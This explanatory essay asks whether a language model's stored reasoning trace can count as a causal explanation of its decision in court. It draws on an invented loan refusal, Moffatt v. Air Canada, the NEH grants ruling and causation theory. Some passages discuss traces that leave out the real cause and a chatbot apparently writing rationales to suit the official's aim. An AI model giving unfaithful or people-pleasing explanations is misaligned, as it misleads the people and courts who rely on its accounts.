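# Whether an AI model's reasoning trace counts as a causal explanation of its decision in court

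## How a language model reaches a decision and how a court reaches a finding

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies now use such programs to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money, pay their insurance claims or interview them for a job. Many current models write out some working, often several paragraphs, before they give an answer. The company can store that text, and if somebody later disputes the decision in court, either side may offer it as an account of why the decision was made. A "reasoning trace" is any stored text that a model wrote on the way to an answer or action.

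Whether a reasoning trace can causally explain a model's decision in court depends on how the model produces its text and on what a court needs before it accepts something as fact. Engineers tend to know the first subject and lawyers the second.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The prompt, or input text, becomes a sequence of tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the loop in which the model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and predicts again from the longer sequence. A two-page refusal letter comes from the same loop as a one-word answer but takes more passes.

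On each pass, the network uses the prompt and all the tokens generated so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes how a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities and a sampling step then picks one token. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/τ) over every token j in the vocabulary. A token's score is z, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampling step picks a token other than the top-scoring one.

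*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one pass with a toy vocabulary of three words. The prompt is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". These are the resulting probabilities at three temperatures:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
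| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The row for temperature 1 comes from the paper, and the other two come from applying the formula to the paper's scores. (The paper's figure for "cat" at temperature 0.5, about 0.90, is a little high.) At temperature 1, the model picks a word other than "cat" about one time in three from the same prompt. The chosen word joins the sequence and every later word depends on it, so two runs that differ at the fourth word can be about quite different things by the fortieth.

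Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two small models and counted the distinct texts they produced. At temperature zero, distinct texts made up about 24% of the outputs of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% of those of Meta's llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems.

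The programmer Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes the leftover variation mainly to the load on the provider's servers. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. That can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different score. The difference matters only where two tokens have nearly equal scores, which is why *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, still treats temperature zero as a large reduction in variance. It also notes that an early divergence can grow more when a model writes long reasoning before its answer, and that some models that reason this way do not accept a temperature of zero.

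A language model can write different text each time it runs and still reach the same result. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model that does not let users set the temperature, three times to write test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time. The number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for 33 of the requirements, though the test cases could differ, and it varied for the other ten. This is only an illustration, because three runs is very few and writing test cases is very different from judging a credit application. Nobody can tell from a single run whether its result would stay the same in another.

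### The numbers nobody writes down

Most of the computation happens between the tokens going in and the scores coming out. The network has many layers, often dozens. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long, and computes new lists from the old ones. These numbers are called activations. In the dog example, the network computes the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by multiplying the final list by a fixed table of numbers and adding a constant for each word.

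Every layer uses fixed tables of this kind, called weights, which are set during training. The network repeatedly predicts the next token of an existing text, a formula measures the error, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody writes a rule about loans into the weights. A lender may put its lending criteria into the prompt, and a lawyer can ask to see those, but the weights contain no list of criteria that anyone could print out.

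The software keeps each token that the sampling step picks, but it ordinarily discards the activations when the job is done. Someone with the weights and the exact text can run the text through the model again and recover very nearly the same activations. These are hard to interpret because they are lists of several thousand unlabeled numbers. The stored text is much easier to read, but it records only which tokens came out. Researchers have to test by experiment whether it also describes the factors that produced the answer, a property they call faithfulness.

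### Reasoning models and agents

An ordinary model can answer a yes-or-no question in its first token. When it does, all the computation behind the answer happens in its activations. Any justification the model writes afterward cannot have influenced that answer.

A reasoning model generates a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it generates the answer. Developers usually train such a model by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and adjusting the weights to favour whatever text led to correct ones. The loop is the same as before, but the chain of thought is already in the sequence when the model generates the answer, so it can affect the answer. The prompt is still in the sequence too, so a detail on an application form is available on every pass and can affect the answer even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

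An agent is a model connected to other software. The model produces only text, but that text can include a tool call, a structured request such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The other software carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence as more tokens, and the model continues generating from there. That software can also keep an action log, which records each tool call with its result and time and does not depend on the model's own account of what it did.

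### Who decides what in a civil case

A civil case is a dispute over rights, money or an order to do something, as opposed to a criminal prosecution. The judge answers questions of law, such as whether a statute forbids lenders to use a person's address. Questions of fact, such as whether a particular lender did use a person's address, go to the fact-finder, which is the jury or a judge sitting without one. The *Preliminary Instructions* (Ninth Circuit Jury Instructions Committee, 2025) are model texts that federal judges in the western United States can read to jurors. They instruct jurors to find the facts from all the evidence and to apply the law as the judge gives it to them, whether they agree with it or not. The committee cautions that the court of appeals does not adopt these models as definitive.

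A scientist can report an inconclusive result, but a court has to give judgment for one party, even though the fact-finder will often be unsure. The court therefore assigns one party the burden of proof on each claim. In most civil cases the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which requires that party to persuade the fact-finder that the claim is "more probably true than not true". If the evidence is exactly balanced, the party with the burden loses. Some claims need clear and convincing evidence, enough for a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Criminal cases have a still higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. California's jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2003), tells civil jurors that this standard belongs to criminal trials.

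Much of the evidence that reaches a fact-finder is circumstantial, meaning it proves one fact from which a person may infer another. In the Ninth Circuit committee's example, someone who wakes to a wet sidewalk may conclude that it rained overnight, but a garden hose left running would also explain the water. American federal law does not rank circumstantial evidence below direct evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, and jurors weigh both using reason and common sense.

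Before any trial there is discovery, the stage at which each side can require the other to hand over relevant records. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces, covers any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. One of the factors in proportionality is how much access each party already has to the information, which helps a person facing a company that holds all the files. Rule 34, in the text that 

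Federal Rule 34, as described in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34*, lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information that the other party holds. A stored chain of thought fits that description as well as an e-mail does. But a party can object that some data would cost too much to retrieve, and a judge can order that trade secrets stay sealed or be disclosed only on set terms.

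Material that is open to discovery may still never reach the jury. Under Rule 104 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the fact-finder may consider it at all. The threshold for relevance is low, since evidence needs only "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable (*Federal Rules of Evidence*, House Judiciary Committee print, 2025). Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it. Under Rule 403, for instance, the judge may exclude an item when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The judge can also admit an item for one purpose and tell the jurors to ignore it for any other.

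Weight is how much an admitted item proves, and the fact-finder decides it. In North Carolina, the court rules only on admissibility and leaves weight and credibility to the jury, according to the UNC School of Government's *Preliminary Questions [Rule 104]*. A party that fails to keep an item out can therefore still offer evidence that it is unreliable, and the jury may give it no weight.

Much of this procedure is specific to the United States. Courts in continental Europe generally hear civil cases without a jury, so the judge who rules on the evidence also weighs it, and parties have narrower rights to see each other's files. The standard of proof can also differ. A German judge must normally be convinced that a claim is true, which appears stricter than the "more likely than not" standard.

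### The loan refusal

In this invented case, the owner of a small repair business applies online for a loan. The form asks for the amount and purpose of the loan, the firm's turnover and debts, the date it began trading, and its address, including the postcode (ZIP code). The firm has been trading for fourteen months.

The lender handles applications with an agent built on a reasoning model, which it rents from an outside developer. The lender's software puts the whole form into the prompt, along with instructions to assess whether the applicant can repay. The instructions list trading history among the things to consider and do not mention location. The model writes one tool call to request the firm's credit record, which shows no missed payments. The model then generates a chain of thought of several paragraphs that goes over the turnover and the debts, describes fourteen months as a short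 trading history, and concludes that the lender should refuse. The chain of thought does not mention the postcode. The final answer is a refusal, and no employee reviews it before the lender sends a letter giving the short trading history as the reason.

The applicant suspects that her postcode decided the outcome. In many cities, a postcode strongly indicates residents' income or ethnic origin. She sues, and in discovery the lender hands over the form, the prompt, the chain of thought and the action log. The lender denies that the postcode played any part and cites the chain of thought as evidence. The model has run on her application only once.

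## Why "the model decided" does not answer a court's question

Suppose the loan applicant's lawyer asks a manager at trial why the lender refused the loan, and the manager replies that the model decided. The lawyer could be asking for any of four different things, and the reply, though it may well be true, provides none of them.

The lawyer may want to know what caused the refusal, meaning which features of the application, the instructions or the model made the difference between a refusal and a loan. She may want the reasons the lender or the model gave. She may already know those reasons and dispute that they justify a refusal under the lender's criteria or the law. Or she may want to know who is responsible, and so who pays if the refusal was unlawful.

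The answers can differ. The refusal letter gives short trading history as the reason, and many lenders would consider it a good one, but the postcode could still have caused the refusal. Or the trading history could have caused it even though the lender's written policy accepts any firm that has traded for a year. The letter would then give the true cause but a poor justification. Neither the cause nor the justification settles whether the lender or the outside developer owes the applicant anything.

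"The model decided" does not explain what caused a particular application to fail, because the same model also processed the applications that succeeded. It gives no reason that a court could assess as a justification, and it attributes responsibility to software, which cannot be sued.

### Who can be liable

The argument against accepting "the model decided" as an answer has three premises. First, courts impose liability on legal persons, which include people, companies and public bodies, but not software. Second, under many legal rules, the outcome depends on the actual reason for a decision. Third, the opposing party must have a fair chance to contest that reason. If all three hold, whoever used the model must give a reason and answer for it.

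A Canadian dispute tested the premise about persons. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) reproduces the tribunal's account of the facts. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot's text suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but airline employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880 in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

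In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called that "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for the information there. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

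Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. None of these findings concerns why the chatbot generated a false statement. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the tribunal decided the case without it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision, which does not bind other courts, as an incremental development of earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

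A legislature could make an AI model a legal person, as companies already are. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one. Even if a model could own money and defend a lawsuit, that would only settle who pays, and the applicant would still not know what caused her refusal.

### Rules that need no reason

The premise about actual reasons is easier to attack, because much of the law doesn't require proof of them. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took every care. If a defective kettle burns a customer, the customer must show that the defect caused the burn, but not why the factory produced a defective kettle. Contract law is often similar. A bank that has promised a loan and doesn't pay it out is in breach, whatever its reasons.

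This objection is correct, which is why the premise covers many rules rather than all of them. The manager's reply still fails, though, because "the model decided" is also no defence under rules that ignore reasons.

Discrimination law has both kinds of rule. A claim of intentional discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, depends on why the defendant acted. A disparate impact claim depends on effects, so a policy that falls much more heavily on one ethnic group can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless the defendant can justify it. For that claim, the loan applicant would need figures on many applicants more than the reasoning trace from her own case.

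In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main US federal regulator of consumer lending, proposed removing effects-based claims from Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An applicant who can argue only intentional discrimination has to prove the actual reason for the credit decision.

### The humanities grants case

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the United States government gave a federal court nearly the same answer as the manager. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025 it sent notices terminating more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and writers sued.

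In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026 without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, had run the process. One of them, Justin Fox, used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to look for connections to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in grants that the agency's own staff had marked as having none.

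Fox pasted each grant's short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT. Using a standard prompt, he asked whether the description related "at all to DEI" and required an answer of under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications. Fox then copied the answers into the lists of grants to terminate, under the heading "DEI Rationale".

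Some of the rationales are baffling. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation restated the project, added "#DEI", and exceeded the character limit at nearly 180 characters. For a whaling museum, the rationale was that it would "create an inclusive and impactful experience"; for a Dutch colonial house in Albany, that restoring it would celebrate the period's architecture; and for a medical humanities course at Georgetown University, the well-being of the students.

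McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what Fox was looking for and had supplied rationales to satisfy him. That is possible, but she did not say whether Fox started a new conversation for each grant. If he did, the earlier requests were not in the model's input and could not have directly influenced the answer. ChatGPT also returned "No" for some grants. The words "at all" may explain more, since almost any project about history or culture relates to diversity in some way. McMahon also thought the framing captured descriptions with only general references to history, culture or identity.

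#### Whose classification it was

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. Judge McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not point to one grant he had kept after reading a DEI rationale and disagreeing with it. McMahon held that once officials adopt AI-generated classifications in official actions, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

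The signature on the notices did not settle who was responsible either. The notices went out under the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but DOGE staff had drafted them and typed his signature. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He had e-mailed DOGE asking it to spare the grants whose rationales showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same e-mail that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request.

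The judge found three violations, which depended on the government's reasons to different degrees. DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, so the terminations would have been unlawful whatever the reason. The free speech violation depended on the reason, because the government had penalised grants for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their connection with the Biden administration. The equal protection violation depended on the criteria officials used to select grants, which included race, religion, sex and other protected traits. The court had to review the sorting by race just as strictly whatever the officials' motive.

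McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to review whether an agency has given a genuine and reasoned explanation. Her opinion therefore doesn't settle whether a chatbot's one-line rationale could ever count as such an explanation.

#### "Yes" came before the explanation

The prompt required ChatGPT to answer first and then explain. The model generated "Yes." before it wrote any of the explanation, so the visible explanation cannot have caused the answer.

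The explanation might still be accurate. The network could have computed something about Black history in its activations, generated "Yes." as a result, and then written a sentence that mentioned Black history. But it could equally have written that sentence if something else had produced the "Yes", because the explanation only has to fit the answer and the description the network was given.

McMahon's account of the review does not name the version of ChatGPT that Fox used. In March 2025, ChatGPT offered both ordinary models such as GPT-4o and reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini, whose chain of thought users saw at most in summary. If Fox used a reasoning model, hidden text could have influenced the "Yes". The one-line rationale would still have come after the "Yes", and the relevant evidence would be the hidden text. The spreadsheet answers that McMahon quotes contain no such text.

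Parts of the opinion treat the rationales as if they revealed the cause anyway. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, after the Civil War. ChatGPT's rationale was that the film explored an event with a significant effect on Black civil rights. McMahon concluded that in hundreds of such cases ChatGPT had classified a grant solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. The rationale can't support "solely" because it only identifies a feature the model mentioned, and leaves open whether that feature produced the "Yes" and whether others contributed.

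This problem does not undermine the judgment, because the judgment concerns the officials' reasons, and there was better evidence of those. Before he used ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "Tribal", "BIPOC" and "Gay". Whatever had produced ChatGPT's "Yes" on the Colfax grant, Fox endorsed the rationale as his own when he testified that he agreed with the label because the film focused on "a singular race". Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep.

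McMahon also compared two grants for programmes about war and military service. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for one about Chinese American veterans and "No" for one that involved veterans in West Texas. This is stronger evidence about the model than any rationale, because it shows the answer changing with the input. But the projects also differed in other ways, since one was a series of discussions about veterans' experiences and the other had participants read novels, comics and poems about war. A cleaner comparison would change only the ethnicity in one description and run both versions many times.

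Even a reliable account of ChatGPT's "Yes" would not fully explain the terminations. The judge counted 1,057 grants that DOGE terminated because of a DEI label "and that basis alone". DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. If those figures cover the same pool, DOGE cancelled roughly 420 grants that had no DEI label, about nine in ten of those without one. Most grants would then have been cancelled even after a "No" from ChatGPT, so the "Yes" may often have made no difference. The court did not have to resolve this, because terminating a grant for its association with the previous administration was also unconstitutional.

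Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations. It was not clear whether the government would appeal when Manila Bulletin's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) appeared the next day.

### The right to contest a reason

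The plaintiffs in the grants case nearly had no explanation for the terminations that they could contest. The termination notices cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but did not mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents. McMahon found that none of them explained how the grants had been selected, and she ordered the government to produce more. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

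The loan applicant can contest the refusal without knowing the reason for it by showing that her firm earns enough to repay, and a cooperative lender might reconsider. But a court usually can't make the lender reconsider, because lenders generally have no duty to lend to everyone who could repay. Her legal claim depends on the refusal having an unlawful reason, and she can't challenge a reason she has never seen. Several laws therefore require a company to explain a decision before anyone sues.

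#### European Union law

The leading EU case began with a phone contract worth €10 a month. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

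In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. The explanation must concern the individual case and can include how different data would have affected the result.

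Unlike a formula, a reasoning trace is readable and concerns one person's case. But if the postcode affected the refusal and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace does not describe what the lender's system "actually applied". The ruling concerned a credit assessment, not a language model's written reasoning, so it leaves open whether a company could satisfy the duty by handing over a trace. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

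Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a company or public body makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. "The model decided" would not be enough, because the model's role is only part of what she can ask about. Article 86 does not expressly require an account of what caused the model's output.

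The right is currently narrower than it seems. High-risk systems include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, which might cover the repair business if its owner trades in her own name but probably not if it is a company. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR may take precedence. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2027. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, but this argument is risky because the provision that defines which systems are high-risk appears to have been postponed too.

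#### Credit refusals in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer or small business must give the specific principal reasons or, in some cases, tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and "the model decided" is no more specific.

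The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a credit-scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand its connection with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the repair firm, "length of time in business" would be enough if that was a principal reason.

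In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that a lender can't excuse itself from these duties because its algorithm is too complex to understand. The Bureau can withdraw guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and the Bureau's November 2025 proposal on effects-based claims left it in place.

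A language model that reads an application form fits awkwardly into these rules. Regulation B reserves the term "credit scoring system" for statistically validated systems and treats every other method as "judgmental". The lender's agent would probably count as judgmental unless the lender had validated it. Under the commentary, the reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. At this lender, no employee reviewed the application before the letter went out, and the reason in the letter came from the chain of thought.

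## What would make a trace a causal explanation

The refusal letter and the chain of thought both give a short trading history as the lender's reason, though the chain of thought does so at greater length. Whether either is a causal explanation depends on how the refusal came about. A causal explanation of a decision correctly identifies the factors that, on that occasion, made the difference between the decision and a stated alternative, which here is a loan.

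A claim about one occasion differs from a claim about a general tendency. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year. A study of ten thousand applications might show that the lender's model tends to penalise young firms, but the owner of the repair business would not know whether fourteen months of trading made the difference to her application.

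### Change one thing at a time

Under the usual legal test, called the but-for test, a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the United States Supreme Court applied this test to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to treat workers worse "because of" their sex and certain other traits. Three employers had allegedly dismissed workers for being gay or transgender. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a court applying the test has to "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. He gave the example of two employees, both attracted to men, who are alike in every relevant way except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer dismisses only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal.

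An outcome can have several but-for causes. Gorsuch's example is a collision that happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. An employer therefore can't escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. In the loan case, the model might refuse young firms from one district but lend to older firms there and to equally young firms elsewhere. The applicant would then have got the loan if it had been older or had a different address. A chain of thought that mentioned only its short trading history would give a real cause but omit the address, which is the cause the lawsuit is about.

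Statutes differ in how strong a causal link they require. Since 1991, workers have also been able to win under Title VII by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", sometimes even if it was not a but-for cause. Section 1981 of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which covers racial discrimination in contracts such as loans, is stricter. In *Comcast*, another 2020 case, the Supreme Court unanimously required the plaintiff to show that race was a but-for cause, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

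Proving that the postcode caused the refusal would not prove that the applicant's ethnicity did. If her ethnicity were different but her postcode the same, the model would presumably still refuse her, unless something else on the form revealed her ethnicity. Gorsuch described homosexuality and transgender status as "inextricably bound up with sex", whereas a postcode is only correlated with ethnicity. To prove intentional racial discrimination, she would need further evidence, such as proof that the lender used postcodes as a substitute for race.

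### When two factors are each enough

The but-for test fails when either of two factors would have been enough to produce the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a forest that is also struck by lightning, where either would have burned the forest down. The fire would still have happened without the match or without the lightning, so the test finds that neither caused it. The same problem could arise if the lender's agent refused every firm with less than two years' trading and also every firm from certain postcodes. If a firm met both conditions, changing only one of them would still leave it refused.

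In a harder case, one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Similarly, the lender's software might have rejected the firm for its postcode before the model ran, when the model would have refused it for its short trading history. The postcode would then have caused the refusal, even though the model would have refused the firm anyway.

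American courts developed the substantial-factor test partly to handle fires that merged. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's supreme court accepted that a railway could be liable when its fire had merged with another, if the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The test gives a sensible answer for fires, but it includes no method for measuring a factor's contribution. Jurors applying it to a reasoning trace might judge a factor by how much of the text discusses it.

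The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a more exact test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes a cause under this test as "a necessary element of a set of antecedent actual conditions that was sufficient" for the result. If the agent refuses every firm from certain postcodes, that practice and the applicant's postcode are together enough for a refusal. The practice is not enough without her postcode, so the postcode is a cause. By the same reasoning, the trading history is also a cause.

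Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". In one case he discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would wrongly make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death with or without that condition. If the sufficient set needs that condition, it might also need her lack of immunity and the absence of an antidote. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) defines sufficiency, and the repaired test often agrees with the definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl.

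Halpern and Pearl's definition starts with a list of variables and an equation for each one that depends on others. For the fire, the equation is that the forest burns if there is a match or lightning. The definition then applies the but-for test while holding some of the other variables fixed. The 2005 version can set the lightning to "none" even though lightning struck. The forest then burns only if there is a match, so the match is a cause.

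Halpern's 2015 revision allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. In the bottle case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle would stay whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. In the forest, holding variables at their actual values never makes the fire depend on the match alone or the lightning alone, so the revision treats the two as parts of one joint cause.

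A court could apply any of these definitions to the lender that has two sufficient grounds for refusing the loan. Someone would have to change the postcode and the trading history separately and together. If only the joint change produced a loan, both factors would be causes under NESS and the 2005 definition, and parts of a cause under the 2015 definition.

There is no agreed definition of actual causation for the hard cases. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of variations on Pearl's original definition and argues that testing them against intuitions about examples can't produce a consensus. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. But he proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of his own definition, so those versions differ only on whether something that isn't a but-for cause can still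 be a cause.

#### Compared with what?

Changing a factor requires choosing a new value for it, and that choice can decide the result. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second defendant's discharge is not a cause under Halpern's analysis. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second's 13 would have made the difference between injury and no injury, so the second's discharge counts as a cause.

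Changing fourteen months to fifteen on the loan form may not affect the refusal, but changing it to ten years may produce a loan. Likewise, the applicant may still be refused with a neighbouring postcode but approved with one from a wealthy district. An expert who testifies that the postcode caused the refusal therefore has to say which postcode they are comparing it with and defend that choice.

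### A model that might have answered differently anyway

Jurors can often apply the but-for test using everyday knowledge, such as what happens when a driver runs a red light. Few know from experience how a postcode affects a neural network's scores. Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, points out that the laws of physics can't reveal the origins of algorithmic bias either. However, a tester can run the same loan application again with a different postcode, which isn't possible with a collision.

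Because the model samples its output at random, a single re-run proves little. If the new postcode leads to a loan, a second run with the original postcode might have led to one too. Halpern's equations are deterministic, and he puts whatever they leave out into background variables. For a language model, these include the random numbers used in sampling and the small rounding differences between runs. With a complete record of them, a tester could replay the decision and change only the postcode. Even then, the result could depend on how the software converts a random number into a token, which has nothing to do with credit.

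Without such a record, the question has to be about probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both were in fact present:

PN = P(Yₓ′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

Here X means that the form has the applicant's postcode, and Y means that the model refuses. Yₓ′ is the result the model would have given with the comparison postcode. The part after the vertical bar restricts the question to cases like hers, where the form had the original postcode and the model refused.

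No experiment can measure this probability directly, because no single run can use both postcodes. A tester can measure two refusal rates instead. Let p be the share of runs that end in refusal on the original application, and q the share that do so with the postcode changed. Then:

max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

The possible runs are like a pack of cards, with one card for each equally likely set of random numbers. The front of each card gives the result with the applicant's postcode, and the back gives the result with the other postcode. "Refuse" appears on a share p of the fronts and a share q of the backs. Each re-run reveals one side of one card, so many runs reveal p and q but not how the sides match up. The applicant's refusal came from a card with "refuse" on the front. The probability of necessity is the chance that this card has "lend" on the back, which depends on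 how the sides match up.

That chance is lowest when as many cards as possible have "refuse" on both sides. If p is greater than q, the remaining cards with "refuse" on the front, a share p − q of the pack, must have "lend" on the back. Dividing p − q by p gives their share among the refusals, which is the lower bound. If q is at least as large as p, there need not be any such cards, so the lower bound is zero.

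The probability is highest when as many "lend" backs as possible are on cards with "refuse" fronts. "Lend" backs make up a share 1 − q of the pack. If there are enough of them for every card with a "refuse" front, the probability could be 1. Otherwise it can be at most (1 − q)/p.

Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The bounds require that nothing else affects both the postcode and the result. A re-run test meets this requirement because the tester sets the postcode and leaves the rest of the form unchanged. A comparison of real applicants from two districts generally doesn't, because the applicants also differ in income, debts and much else.

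#### What the bounds can prove

If p is more than twice q, the lower bound is above one half, so the postcode was more probably than not a but-for cause of the refusal. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk before finding a defendant responsible, and they call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A smaller ratio does not show that the probability is below one half.

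Equal refusal rates don't rule out the postcode as a cause either. If the model refuses half the time with each postcode, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1. But if the model always refuses the original application, p is 1 and the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − q.

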